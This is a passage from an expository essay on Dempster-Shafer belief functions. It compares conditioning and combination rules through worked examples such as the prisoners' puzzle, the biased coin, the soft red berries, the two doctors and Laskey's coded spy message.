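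Dempster conditioning fails this half in the puzzle, because 1/3 is less than 1/2. Envelope conditioning fails the upper half, because the belief that a is spared is 1/3 before the jailer speaks and 0 after either answer. The plausibility rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so an exact probability widens to an interval whatever the answer is. This is dilation, which Gong and Meng define as the interval for an event growing in both directions, or in one direction without shrinking in the other, under every possible answer.

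Dilation occurs here because a's chance given the jailer's answer depends on α, which describes the jailer's habits, whereas his initial chance of 1/3 does not. It need not mean that the prisoner knows less after hearing the answer. The two answers cannot both raise a's chance above 1/3. If x is his true chance after "b" and y is his true chance after "c", then y = (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x), so x = 1/2 goes with y = 0, and x = 1/3 goes with y = 1/3. Reporting 0 to 1/2 for each answer separately omits this relation between x and y.

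Dempster conditioning, like envelope conditioning, can cause dilation. Gong and Meng describe an imaginary poll on the 2016 American election that asks people which candidate they support and which party they identify with. Of those polled, 40% answer both questions, 20% answer only the candidate question, 20% only the party question, and 20% neither, with every answer equally common within its group. Clinton's share of the vote then lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, widens the interval for a vote for Clinton to about 0.29 to 0.71 under Dempster conditioning and 0.17 to 0.83 under envelope conditioning. The geometric rule narrows it to 1/3 to 2/3. Gong and Meng prove that whenever Dempster's rule dilates the interval for an event in this way, the geometric rule contracts it, and vice versa.

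### Sure loss, or a refusal to learn

The failures have different costs for someone who bets. Suppose an onlooker uses Dempster conditioning and can trade tickets that pay $100 if a is spared. Before the jailer speaks, she values a ticket at $33.33 and would sell one for $40. Afterwards she values it at $50, whatever the jailer said, and would buy one for $45. If she makes both trades, the tickets cancel out and she loses $5. Gong and Meng call this sure loss. It arises when every possible answer moves the whole interval for an event above its old upper bound, or every answer moves it below its old lower bound. They prove that envelope conditioning never causes it.

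An onlooker who uses envelope conditioning may instead turn down a good bet. At a price of $30, the ticket has an expected profit of $3.33 before the jailer speaks, so she would buy it then. After either answer, the chance that a is spared may be as low as 0, so if she is cautious she refuses to buy. She would therefore rather not hear the answer. Her choices violate a principle that Pearl quotes from the statistician L. J. Savage, which says that anyone who would not prefer one option to another after learning B, or after learning not-B, should not prefer it before learning which is true. Fagin and Halpern's proof covers only the version of this principle for lower bounds.

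Gong and Meng hold that which failure is worse depends on how the numbers are used. If they are betting prices, a sure loss is unacceptable, while dilation only keeps someone out of a bet. If they are estimates of a true probability, an interval that always widens defeats the purpose of learning, whereas intervals that do not overlap are common in statistics and may do no harm.

Envelope conditioning has another drawback, which they also prove. If A starts with belief 0 and plausibility 1, then "A and B" and "B and not-A" both have belief 0, so the formulas give 0 and 1 again for any B with positive belief. Someone who starts in total ignorance about A therefore never learns anything about it, however strong the evidence. With Dempster conditioning, they can learn, as in the sandwich example. Gong and Meng observe that avoiding sure loss and being able to learn when starting from ignorance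 both look like basic requirements, yet none of the three rules meets both.

Kyburg knew that Dempster had preferred his own rule partly for this reason, and replied that designers of expert systems do not need to start from zero information. That is reasonable where they have records to draw on, but one attraction of belief functions was that people could start without them. Pearl thought the envelope bounds were usually too wide to be informative, and were useful mainly for showing where a system's knowledge is incomplete.

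Rules between the extremes keep the distributions that gave B at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability that any of them gave it, an idea that Augustin and Schollmeyer credit to Marco Cattaneo. A fraction of 0 gives envelope conditioning and a fraction of 1 gives Dempster conditioning. In the puzzle, a fraction of 0.75 excludes every α below 1/2, and the chance that a is spared then ranges from 1/3 to 1/2. Any higher fraction leads to sure loss again, because the new lower bound exceeds 1/3 after either answer.

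Economists have continued to develop the maximum likelihood idea. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, a person starts with one benchmark distribution and a set of other plausible ones. When information arrives, the person uses maximum likelihood to choose a new distribution from the set and then applies Bayes' rule to it. The paper presents this as a model that fits most of the commonly observed biases in probabilistic reasoning, which does not by itself show that people should reason this way.

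### What could the prisoner have learned?

Shafer's defence starts with how the prisoner learned that b will die. Suppose a had asked, "Will b be executed?" A "yes" would properly raise his chance of survival to 1/2, because a "no" was possible and would have lowered it to 0. In the actual case, the jailer could never name a, so whichever name he gave would leave a among the possible survivors. In both cases a learns that b will die, but this should affect his beliefs differently.

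Shafer holds that conditioning is strictly justified only under a protocol, a set of rules that specifies what one may learn at each stage. Bayesians often condition without one, which he accepts if nothing has systematically biased the choice of information. The jailer's choice is biased in this way. Dempster's rule similarly requires that the two bodies of evidence be independent and interact without bias, so he concludes that the puzzle violates the requirements of both conditioning and Dempster's rule.

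This defence works best when the frame lists only the three prisoners. Conditioning on "a or c will be spared" then gives 1/2 by ordinary probability as well, so the puzzle does not count against belief functions in particular. But Fagin and Halpern's frame also includes the jailer's answer, and specifies that a will hear one of two names. Shafer replies that such a partial protocol does not rule out bias when some of the probabilities are missing. He also says that if someone really chose the spared prisoner at random, the problem is essentially one of probability bounds. He therefore does not defend the 1/2 in this case. He allows that Dempster's rule might be appropriate if the equal beliefs came from evidence like Betty's testimony, where the link between the evidence and the question holds only on one occasion.

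He replies that the sandwich principle has force only when we know that we will learn either B or not-B. He admits that if belief in A is then certain to rise, "it seems odd that it should not be up already." In Pearl's sandwich example, Paul is in that situation, since Mary has offered to tell him which sandwich she made and has no reason to mislead him. The defence from protocols therefore does not answer Pearl's example.

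Gong and Meng use Shafer's idea to decide which rule suits which kind of information. In an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler, and nobody knows who is more likely to win. Someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won. Dempster conditioning gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2. Envelope conditioning leaves his chance anywhere from 0 to 1 and widens the chance of heads from 1/2 to the same interval.

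The witness may have seen both events and noticed that they happened to match. In that case we do not know how the toss and the fight were related, so Gong and Meng think the wide interval makes sense. Or the witness may know that the coin decided the fight, so the fight was a toss-up too and 1/2 is right. The report then adds a fact about how the situation works, and "the results match" and "the results differ" are no longer two possible outcomes of one experiment. The sandwich principle would not apply, because we would have no single probability model in which to average over both.

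Shafer (2021) welcomed their article in a comment, *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, but drew a more sceptical conclusion. Three yes-or-no observations have 8 possible sequences of results and therefore 256 events, but a person can be in only 7 positions before the last result arrives. Nobody will ever need to condition on most of the events, and he calls the idea of a method for updating on any of them "illusory". Bayesians often answer that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact of having learned it. Shafer replies that this requires a probability model of the whole learning process, which people often cannot supply. He thinks people need other tools for evidence nobody anticipated, including Dempster's and his own.

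### Learning in stages

Envelope conditioning has a practical weakness when people learn things one at a time, as they usually do. Suppose a parcel is in the kitchen with probability 1/4, in the hall with probability 1/4, and upstairs with probability 1/2. Upstairs has a study and an attic, and we know nothing about how the 1/2 divides between them. We first learn that the parcel is not in the attic, and later that it is not in the study.

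If we condition on both facts at once, only the kitchen and the hall remain. They were equally probable, so each now has probability 1/2.

If we condition only on "not in the attic", the kitchen's probability depends on how much of the 1/2 belonged to the study. It ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, as does the hall's. The two rooms are still equally probable under every distribution in the set, but the bounds do not show this. The same bounds appear in Fagin and Halpern's earlier example of two equally probable outcomes. If we keep only these bounds and then learn "not in the study", the formula gives the kitchen a lower bound of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3 and an upper bound of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

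Learning the facts in two steps has turned an exact 1/2 into an interval from 1/3 to 2/3. If we learn them in the opposite order, first that the parcel is downstairs and then that it is not in the attic, the answer stays at 1/2. The cause is the same loss of information that Black found in his coin experiments. The second step conditions every distribution within the stored bounds, including some that the first step could not have produced.

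Dempster conditioning does not have this problem. Learning "not in the attic" moves the whole 1/2 to the study, and learning "not in the study" then removes it. The kitchen and the hall are left with 1/4 each, which becomes 1/2 each after rescaling. In general, cutting every set down to B and then to C leaves the same sets as cutting them down to C and then to B, and rescaling twice has the same effect as rescaling once at the end.

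Pearl considers this dependence on order a serious drawback of envelope conditioning, because a reasoning system could not process evidence as it arrives. Shafer is less troubled, because a protocol fixes the order in which one learns things. He regards the freedom to reverse it as "more a curious accident than a basic principle". But the parcel example raises a problem even when the order is fixed, since someone who updates in two steps ends up with a wider interval than someone who learned the same facts together.

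When the evidence is certain, the system can avoid this problem by keeping the original belief function and a record of everything learned since, then conditioning the original on the whole record each time. Keeping the full set of distributions also works, because conditioning each distribution on B and then C gives the same result as conditioning it on C and then B.

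## Combining two bodies of evidence

Dempster's rule can also combine two bodies of evidence that are both uncertain, such as the testimony of Betty and Sally. On the interval reading, each body of evidence has a credal set, so the rule should turn two credal sets into a third in some sensible way. But Pearl wrote that the relation between the original sets and the resulting one "defies a natural explanation".

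### Two flips of a biased coin

Black tests the rule on two flips of a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.5 and 1. Each flip has a mass of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on {heads, tails}. Black combines two copies of this mass function, one for each flip.

| First flip | Second flip | Mass | Outcomes that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.25 | HH |
| heads | either | 0.25 | HH, HT |
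| either | heads | 0.25 | HH, TH |
| either | either | 0.25 | all four |

Only the first of these sets lies inside "the flips agree", so that event has a belief of 0.25. Its true lower bound is 0.5. If the chances of heads on the two flips are θ₁ and θ₂, the probability that they agree is

θ₁θ₂ + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) = 0.5 + 2(θ₁ − 0.5)(θ₂ − 0.5)

This is at least 0.5 because neither chance is below 0.5. If the same coin is flipped twice, the rule also gives "anything but HT" and "anything but TH" a belief of 0.5 each, although the lowest probability of each is 0.75.

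The bound for "the flips agree" is too loose because the mass in the last row can go to any outcome, including HT, as if one coin's result could depend on the other's. Dempster's rule treats the sources of the two mass functions as independent, but not the flips. The example led Black to ask what kind of independence the rule assumes.

Loose bounds at least don't exclude probabilities they should include. If we divide the masses for each flip among their members and multiply the two resulting distributions, the product is one way of dividing the combined masses, so it belongs to the credal set of the result. This is true for any two mass functions about separate questions. When both concern the same question, the rule intersects their sets and may discard some of the products of their masses, so the result is no longer guaranteed to include every distribution it should. This is why conditioning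 could give bounds that were too tight.

### Two experimenters who agree

In another of Black's examples, two independent experimenters each assess the probability of heads as 0.25. Multiplying their masses gives 0.0625 for heads and 0.5625 for tails. The remaining 0.375 is contradictory, and rescaling gives heads a probability of 0.0625 ÷ 0.625 = 0.1.

This is hard to understand on the interval reading. The two experimenters' credal sets contain the same single distribution, yet the combined result excludes the value they agree on.

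The calculation is easier to understand using odds. A probability of 0.25 means odds of 1:3, and here Dempster's rule multiplies the two experimenters' odds, which gives 1:9, or a probability of 0.1. Bayes' rule also uses multiplication. It multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence (how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis compared with the other). So 0.1 is correct if heads and tails were equally probable to begin with and each experimenter has separate evidence that is three times as probable if the coin landed tails.

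The table assumes that the experimenters share a prior and that their evidence is independent given how the coin landed. The same reports lead to a different answer if the prior is different.

| Prior probability of heads | Likelihood ratio of each experimenter's evidence | Probability of heads from all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1:3 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1:1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3:1 | 0.5 |

If both experimenters relied on the same evidence, the second report adds nothing and the answer should stay at 0.25. Black considers this case more common and finds the rule's answer to it unacceptable.

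Dempster's rule is not always suitable even when the bodies of evidence are separate. Suppose two experimenters each toss the coin 100 times and get 25 heads. Together they have 50 heads in 200 tosses, so their best estimate of the coin's chance of heads is still 0.25. The rule gives a different answer, which suits evidence about how one particular toss landed, such as two separate glimpses of the coin on the floor.

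The same ambiguity arises with a single report. In an example from Kyburg, someone looks at a barn in bad light and gives 0.8 support to the proposition that there is a squirrel on the roof. Suppose the prior probability of a squirrel was 0.1. If 0.8 is the person's final opinion after considering everything, the new probability is simply 0.8. Jeffrey's rule, named after Richard Jeffrey, then revises the probability of any other proposition A:

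new P(A) = P(A given squirrel) × 0.8 + P(A given no squirrel) × 0.2

This assumes that the glimpse changes only how probable a squirrel is, not what a squirrel would imply about A. But if 0.8 is the support from the glimpse alone, we should combine it with the prior. Dempster's rule then makes the probability of a squirrel 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36.

Pearl observed that people often speak in the second way. Someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident in B. If the listener's probability for B was 0.5, Dempster's rule raises it to about 0.56, whereas treating the remark as a final opinion would lower it to 0.2.

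### Soft red berries

Kyburg gives an example, suggested by his colleague Jerry Feldman, in which Dempster's rule seems to do better than a credal set. In a certain area, 70% of the soft berries and 60% of the red berries are good to eat. We want to know the chance that a soft red berry is good.

Dempster's rule gives 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78, which Kyburg finds intuitively appealing. The credal set gives an interval from 0 to 1. Berries that are both soft and red may be a small part of each group, so they could all be good or all bad without contradicting either percentage.

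The rule reaches a single number because it implicitly excludes most of these possibilities. Kyburg lists three conditions that together lead to its answer:

- Half of all berries are good.
- Among good berries, the red ones are soft as often as the rest.
- Among bad berries, the red ones are soft as often as the rest.

The last two conditions assume conditional independence, which Kyburg thinks we might well have reason to accept. The first assumes an even prior, and changing that prior can reverse the conclusion. If 80% of all berries are good, softness and redness each lower the probability that a berry is good. The odds that a soft red berry is good are then (7/3 × 3/2) ÷ 4 = 7/8, a probability of about 0.47.

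Adding the 80% as a third body of evidence would increase the error. Dempster's rule would then multiply 7/3, 3/2 and 4 to get odds of 14:1, or a probability of 0.93. The percentages for soft and red berries already reflect the overall proportion of good berries, so the rule would count that proportion three times.

Kyburg's three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the rule to be correct. It is correct whenever the true odds for soft red berries equal the product of the odds for soft berries and for red berries. This can hold even with an uneven prior, if the dependence between softness and redness exactly cancels the prior's effect. Someone who has only the two percentages cannot tell whether it does.

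### Two doctors who disagree

Black also repeats an objection that Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, raised in 1984. Suppose one doctor gives flu a probability of 0.99 and allergy 0.01, while another gives cold 0.99 and allergy 0.01. Their diagnoses overlap only on allergy, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.0001. The rule rescales this to 1, making allergy certain although both doctors thought it very improbable.

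On the interval reading, the doctors agree that the probability of allergy is exactly 0.01, so a result of 1 is indefensible. The result is easier to defend if the numbers represent separate evidence, because the first doctor has completely ruled out a cold and the second has completely ruled out flu. If both are right, only allergy is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if we treat the numbers as likelihoods and the prior does not exclude allergy. Black acknowledges that other theories also have difficulty with conflicting evidence.

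The certainty comes from the two zeros. If each doctor instead gave 0.98 to their preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the other two, the rule would give flu and cold about 0.497 each and allergy only 0.005.

We can also allow for a doctor being unreliable, as we did with Betty. If each has a 5% chance of being unreliable, we multiply the original masses by 0.95 and put 0.05 on the whole frame. After combination, flu and cold each have a belief of about 0.48, and allergy has about 0.01.

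Another response is to keep the contradictory mass on the empty set instead of discarding it. *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning* (2013) describes this unnormalised form of Dempster's rule. In Zadeh's example, the empty set keeps a mass of 0.9999, which measures the conflict. A large mass on the empty set may mean that the true illness is missing from the frame.

Shafer replied that we can allow for a missing answer without changing the rule, by adding to the frame an answer that none of the evidence counts against. If we add "another illness" to every set in the example, the doctors' preferred sets become {flu, another illness} and {cold, another illness}. No combination is then contradictory, and "another illness" receives the same 0.9999.

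Nic Wilson argued that a valid analysis would not produce extreme conflict, so such conflict is a sign that we should not combine the evidence. Shafer agreed that it can signal a problem, but pointed out that conflict also grows as evidence accumulates. When Betty and Sally contradict each other, the rule discards 81% of the total. With six such pairs of witnesses, each disagreeing about a different matter, it discards more than 99.99%, even though no single disagreement is remarkable.

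Pearl argues that discarding contradictions makes sense only if they are impossible. Two true messages cannot contradict each other, so we can rule out any interpretation under which they do. But if a builder combines the chances that various resources will become unavailable, a contradiction means that the project cannot meet all its constraints, which may happen. Discarding that case means assuming that the project succeeds.

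### Evidence as a change from prior to posterior

In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) distinguish two uses of belief functions, as generalised probabilities and as representations of evidence. They argue that many of the theory's paradoxes come from confusing the two. In their view, updating suits generalised probabilities, and Dempster's rule is suited to combining evidence. The experimenters' result looks strange if we read each 0.25 as a generalised probability, but sensible if we read it as evidence.

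Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, restate the formal version of this account. It starts with a finite set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and a finite set of possible observations. For each hypothesis h, we know the probability μₕ(ob) of making observation ob if h is true. We do not need a prior probability for h. The weight of evidence that ob provides for h is

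w(ob, h) = μₕ(ob) ÷ [the sum of μₕ′(ob) over all hypotheses h′]

For example, suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed and lands heads. Heads has probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the coin lands heads again, combining the weights from the two tosses by Dempster's rule gives 4/5 and 1/5. We get the same weights if we treat the two heads as one observation, which has probability 1 for a double-headed coin and 1/4 for a fair one.

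Combining a prior with the weights by Dempster's rule gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule. This is why Halpern and Fagin describe evidence as a function that takes a prior and returns a posterior. If the prior is even, the posterior equals the weight, which is why Dempster's rule gave correct answers for the experimenters and the berries only with an even prior.

The weights add to 1, but Halpern and Pucella warn against treating them as probabilities. Suppose someone draws the coin at random from a barrel that holds one double-headed coin and a billion fair ones, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. The weight for "double-headed" is about 0.999999, but the posterior probability is only about 0.001. So if we read the weight as a belief, it is not a lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis.

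Weights are informative even without a prior. If Bob knows only that the coin is fair or double-headed, and reasons only from the probabilities under each hypothesis, then for him the chance of heads on the next toss is either 1/2 or 1. Halpern and Pucella note that this is true even after 100 heads in a row, although the weights then show that the evidence overwhelmingly favours the double-headed coin. Their *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2005) covers cases where the likelihoods are uncertain too.

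Shafer's 1976 book represented such evidence differently, dividing each likelihood by the largest one and using the results as the plausibilities of the hypotheses. With this method, the result can depend on whether we treat two observations separately or together. Suppose one observation is twice as probable under the first of two hypotheses, and another is twice as probable under the second. If we treat them together, they favour neither hypothesis, so the method gives total ignorance. If we treat them separately, the method assigns a mass of 0.5 to the hypothesis each observation favours and 0.5 to the frame, and Dempster's rule then gives each hypothesis a belief of 1/3. Halpern and Pucella prefer the weights partly because the weights give more intuitive results when we combine evidence.

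If we use evidence only to turn a prior into a posterior, we may not need belief functions to represent it. Pearl shows that we can replace any mass function with a likelihood for each answer, equal to the total mass on the sets that contain that answer. For Betty's testimony, the likelihoods are 1 for "fell" and 0.1 for "did not fall", a ratio of 10:1. Multiplying likelihoods and applying the prior gives the same result as Dempster's rule, with less computation.

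Belief functions contain more information than these likelihoods. For instance, total ignorance and the uniform distribution have different beliefs and plausibilities, but both give every answer the same likelihood, so both leave any prior unchanged. Pearl asked where anyone would use the extra information, since it disappears once we apply a prior. Shafer would answer that it matters when we have no good basis for a prior, which is when he thinks belief functions are most useful.

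### What independence means for Shafer

Shafer allows Dempster's rule only when the two belief functions are independent. The chances behind them must be independent, and nothing may systematically bias how the two compatibility relations interact. For Betty and Sally, this means that knowing whether Betty is reliable doesn't change the probability that Sally is, and that nobody chose Sally's statement based on whether Betty was reliable. If Sally only repeats what Betty told her, their agreement supports "fell" to degree 0.9, the same as Betty's word alone, not 0.99.

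His 1976 book expressed the same idea on a logarithmic scale, on which the weights of entirely distinct bodies of evidence add. A degree of support s has a weight of −log(1 − s). Using natural logarithms, Betty's 0.9 has a weight of about 2.3, and two such witnesses who agree have a combined weight of about 4.6, which converts back to 0.99. Adding weights supports Dempster's rule only if we already accept this conversion between support and weight, because, as *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) shows, the rule and the conversion determine each other.

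Shafer's condition does not require the witnesses' statements to be independent. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, who kept the interval reading, tried to state the condition within a single probability model. They required "Betty is reliable and says a tree fell" to be independent of "Sally is reliable and says a tree fell". Shafer doubted that we should assume this when both events depend on whether a tree fell.

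Suppose, for example, that a tree falls on the car with probability 0.01, and each witness is reliable with probability 0.9, independently of the other and of the tree. If a reliable witness always reports what happened, each witness correctly reports a fallen tree with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If these two events were independent, they would happen together with probability 0.000081. They actually do so with probability 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081, a hundred times more often, because both require a fallen tree. The correct reports are therefore dependent even though the witnesses' reliabilities are independent.

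Shafer's distinction between chance that affects what evidence means and chance that produces the true answer also limits when we can use Dempster's rule. The random choice of which prisoner to spare is the second kind. Shafer says we should not use the rule to combine several belief functions based on such choices about the same question, because we cannot randomly determine the same answer twice.

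By this standard, we should not use Dempster's rule for the berries, because the 70% and the 60% both measure how often berries are good, not how reliable the evidence about one berry is. The same applies to Black's experimenters if each is reporting how often the coin lands heads. The examples therefore count against using the rule on ordinary probabilities, but not against using it on testimony that meets Shafer's condition.

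Kyburg anticipated the reply that we should use Dempster's rule only when the masses do not come from frequencies. He found this difficult to refute without showing that all useful probabilities come from statistics, but he asked what we should do with a mixture of statistical and intuitive evidence. For example, we might know how often soft berries are good and also have an expert's impression of the berry in front of us. Dempster's rule gives the same result in whatever order we combine evidence, but Kyburg warned that the order may matter if we use the rule for some of the evidence and Bayesian methods for the rest.

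## Whether belief is a lower bound on the probability of the truth

Most of the objections so far take the masses as given and concern which sets of probabilities fit them. Laskey asks whether the chances behind the masses are still right once the evidence arrives. In Shafer's standard story, someone picks a code at random and uses it to send us a true message. Laskey shows that the message we receive is usually evidence about which code the sender used. A belief function leaves out that evidence, so the belief in a proposition can be higher than its probability.

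### A one-word message from a spy

In Laskey's example, a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn. She may see that it will, see that it will not, or see nothing decisive. She reports what she saw in a single code word, using one of two codes chosen at random.

| What the spy saw | Code 1 (chance 1/3) | Code 2 (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| attack | APPLE | APPLE |
| no attack | CHERRY | BANANA |
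| nothing decisive | BANANA | CHERRY |

We receive the word BANANA. We know both codes and the chance that she used each, but not which one she used. In code 1, BANANA means she saw nothing decisive, so both outcomes remain possible. In code 2, it means there will be no attack. The belief function therefore assigns a mass of 1/3 to {attack, no attack} and 2/3 to {no attack}. "No attack" has a belief of 2/3 and a plausibility of 1, while "attack" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/3.

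The example is still used for teaching. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, derives the same masses from it to illustrate what a mass function means. He interprets the belief in a proposition as the probability that the evidence implies it. On the interval reading, 2/3 is also a lower bound on the probability that there will be no attack.

### How the message changes the chances of the codes

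Laskey assumes that the choice of code does not depend on what the spy saw. A Bayesian also needs to know how probable each observation was before the message arrived. Let the prior odds be a:1 that the spy saw "no attack" rather than nothing decisive. BANANA can arise in two ways. Either she saw "no attack" and used code 2, or she saw nothing decisive and used code 1. The odds after the message are therefore

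(a × 2/3) : (1 × 1/3) = 2a : 1

So BANANA doubles the odds that she saw "no attack". The prior probability that she saw an attack coming makes no difference, because neither code turns that observation into BANANA.

Laskey stops at these odds, which concern what the spy saw. To get from there to what the enemy will do, we need one more number. Let r be the chance of no attack when the spy saw nothing decisive. Then

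P(no attack, given BANANA) = (2a + r) ÷ (2a + 1)

If a is 1/4 and r is 1/5, this is 0.7 ÷ 1.5 = 7/15, or about 0.47. The belief of 2/3 is well above that, so it is not a lower bound. The probability of an attack is 8/15, which is above the plausibility of 1/3, so plausibility is not an upper bound either.

Counting cases gives the same answer. If there are 750 missions on which the spy does not see an attack coming, and a = 1/4, she sees "no attack" on 150 of them and nothing decisive on the other 600.

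| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw "no attack" (150 missions) | 50 CHERRY | 100 BANANA |
| Saw nothing decisive (600 missions) | 200 BANANA | 400 CHERRY |

Of the 300 messages that read BANANA, only 100 are in code 2. Those 100 and a fifth of the other 200 are followed by no attack, which makes 140 out of 300. The belief function uses 2/3 as the chance of code 2 because the spy uses that code on two-thirds of all missions, but she uses it on only a third of the missions that produce BANANA. Someone who paid 2/3, the degree of belief, after every BANANA for a ticket worth 1 if there is no attack would lose an average of 0.20 per ticket.

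The belief is too high whenever 2a + 3r is less than 2. If r is 1/5, this happens for any a below 0.7. If r is at least 2/3, the bound always holds, because "no attack" is then probable enough even when the spy saw nothing. Someone who knows nothing about r can rely on the bound only if a is at least 1, that is, if the spy was at least as likely to see "no attack" as to see nothing decisive.

This is consistent with the theorem that every belief function gives the bounds of a set of probabilities, because the theorem takes the masses as given. If we use the chances of the codes given BANANA, which are 2/3 for code 1 and 1/3 for code 2, the lower bound on "no attack" is 1/3 and the upper bound is 1. The true probability, 7/15, lies between them.

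### Equal priors

After BANANA, the chance of code 2 is 2a ÷ (2a + 1), which equals the original 2/3 only if a is 1. Laskey points out that this is a special case of a result Peter Williams published in 1982, in comments on a paper by Shafer. If each code gives the received message exactly one meaning, and all meanings were equally probable beforehand, then the mass on a set A is the posterior probability that the sender's true message was "the answer is in A".

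The proof is short. If π(A) is the prior probability that the true message was A, the probability that the sender meant A and that we received this particular code word is m(A) × π(A), since m(A) is the total chance of the codes that decode the word to A. Dividing by the total over all sets gives

P(the true message was A, given the code word) = m(A)π(A) ÷ Σ m(B)π(B)

If π is the same for every set, it cancels out and leaves m(A). Only sets with mass matter, so in the spy's case only "no attack" and "nothing decisive" need the same prior. Bel(A) is then a lower bound on the probability of A, because it is the posterior probability that the true message implied A, and A may also be true when the message did not imply it.

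The priors in this result are about reports, which makes equality a strange assumption. It means that the spy was as likely to come back with a definite "no" as with nothing, not that an attack was as probable as no attack. Anyone who knows how dark the night was, or how good the spy is, will have an opinion on that. The assumption becomes stranger with more possible answers. In an example from Pichon, the enemy will attack one of five targets. There are 31 non-empty sets of targets, so under equal priors the probability that the report names a single target would be only 5/31, and each of those five reports would be exactly as probable as the report "it could be any of them".

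Laskey calls the assumptions "untenable" for Dempster's rule, which also requires that learning what one sender meant tell us nothing about what the other meant. Suppose two spies independently choose codes from the table and both send BANANA. The rule gives "no attack" a belief of 1 − (1/3 × 1/3) = 8/9. But suppose the spies watched the same camp in the same weather, so that they always see the same thing, and that "no attack" and nothing decisive were equally probable beforehand. The two messages together multiply the odds by 4, so the probability that both saw "no attack" is 4/5. With r = 1/5, the probability of no attack is 4/5 + (1/5 × 1/5) = 0.84, which is less than 8/9.

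Either spy's message alone gives a valid bound, since a = 1. The codes are independent of each other and of what the spies saw, as Shafer's story requires. The bound fails only when we combine the messages, because the rule treats them as reports of two separate observations when there was only one.

### The same belief function from a different code

Laskey's second example changes code 1 so that it indicates only whether the spy has confirmed an attack. Code 2 and the chances of the codes stay the same.

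| What the spy saw | Changed code 1 (chance 1/3) | Code 2 (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| attack | APPLE | APPLE |
| no attack | BANANA | BANANA |
| nothing decisive | BANANA | CHERRY |

The message is again BANANA. In the changed code 1, it means that the spy saw either "no attack" or nothing decisive, so "attack" and "no attack" both remain possible. In code 2, it still means there will be no attack. The masses are therefore still 1/3 on the set containing both possibilities and 2/3 on "no attack".

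The Bayesian answer is different. A spy who saw "no attack" now sends BANANA whichever code she uses, while a spy who saw nothing decisive sends it only in code 1. The odds become

(a × 1) : (1 × 1/3) = 3a : 1

BANANA now triples the odds instead of doubling them, so no Bayesian who keeps the same prior could reach the same conclusion in both examples. The difference comes from how probable each observation makes the message, not from the prior. BANANA is twice as probable given "no attack" as given "nothing decisive" under the original codes, and three times as probable after the change.

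The probability of no attack is now (3a + r) ÷ (3a + 1), and the probability of code 2 is 2a ÷ (3a + 1). The table compares the two examples when r is 1/5. The belief function uses 0.67 as the probability of code 2 in every row, and its belief in "no attack" is also 0.67.

| Prior odds a | Chance of code 2, original | Chance of code 2, changed | P(no attack), original | P(no attack), changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
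| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

With the changed code, the chance of code 2 is below 2/3 for every value of a. It would stay at 2/3 only if the spy were certain to have seen something decisive. The changed code 1 produces BANANA whenever code 2 would, and sometimes when code 2 would not, so BANANA is always evidence for code 1. Equal priors no longer make the belief function agree with Bayes' rule, as they did in the original example.

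Laskey imagines a defender of belief functions answering that BANANA implies "no attack" only under code 2, so the belief should equal the chance of code 2 in both examples. Her Bayesian replies that a spy who saw "no attack" could have sent BANANA only in code 2 before the change, but in either code after it, so "no attack" deserves more belief after the change. Laskey thinks that anyone who accepts equal beliefs in the two examples will probably accept the theory, and that anyone who rejects them disagrees with its foundation. She does not claim to settle the dispute by calculation.

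### Three premises

Her case against the interval reading rests on three premises:

1. The message is evidence about the code and the content together.
2. We should condition on all our evidence.
3. We can always, in principle, assign a prior probability to what the sender meant.

If all three hold, the message changes the chances of the codes except in special cases, and a belief function that keeps the old chances can exceed the true probability.

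On Shafer's view of the first premise, the evidence bears on the attack only through its bearing on the code. Laskey finds this odd because BANANA restricts the combinations of code and content, and so carries information about both. She seems right. We learn that the spy did not both use code 1 and see "no attack", and what that implies about the code depends on how likely the spy was to see "no attack".

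Shafer had considered the alternative on conditioning before Laskey wrote. In a footnote to *Constructive Probability*, he says that it is natural to use the known chances of the codes before we see the coded message, and suggests that it is still natural afterwards. He also describes a rival model in which the true message is an unknown parameter and the coded message is an observation whose probability depends on it. This is Laskey's model without the prior. Shafer comments that without other evidence about the true message, the model "does not seem very useful". In the spy's case, BANANA would favour the message "no attack" over an indecisive message by 2 to 1, but the model would give no probability for either.

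Fisher's fiducial argument, his attempt to do without priors, had already kept the chances after seeing the data. In his memoir, Shafer says that his coded-message story requires us to "continue to believe" the chances of the codes "in the fiducial spirit". Critics had attacked Fisher on the same point. Isaac Levi's *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer* argues that with conditioning and no prior information, "from nothing one gets nothing", and that Fisher must have been willing to give up conditioning. Teddy Seidenfeld's *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* repeats L. J. Savage's joke that Fisher wanted to make the Bayesian omelette without breaking the Bayesian eggs.

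In the example of the spy's message, conditioning every distribution on BANANA leaves the probability of no attack anywhere from 0 to 1 if a and r can take any values. The belief function gives a narrower interval, from 2/3 to 1, only because it keeps the chances of the codes unchanged.

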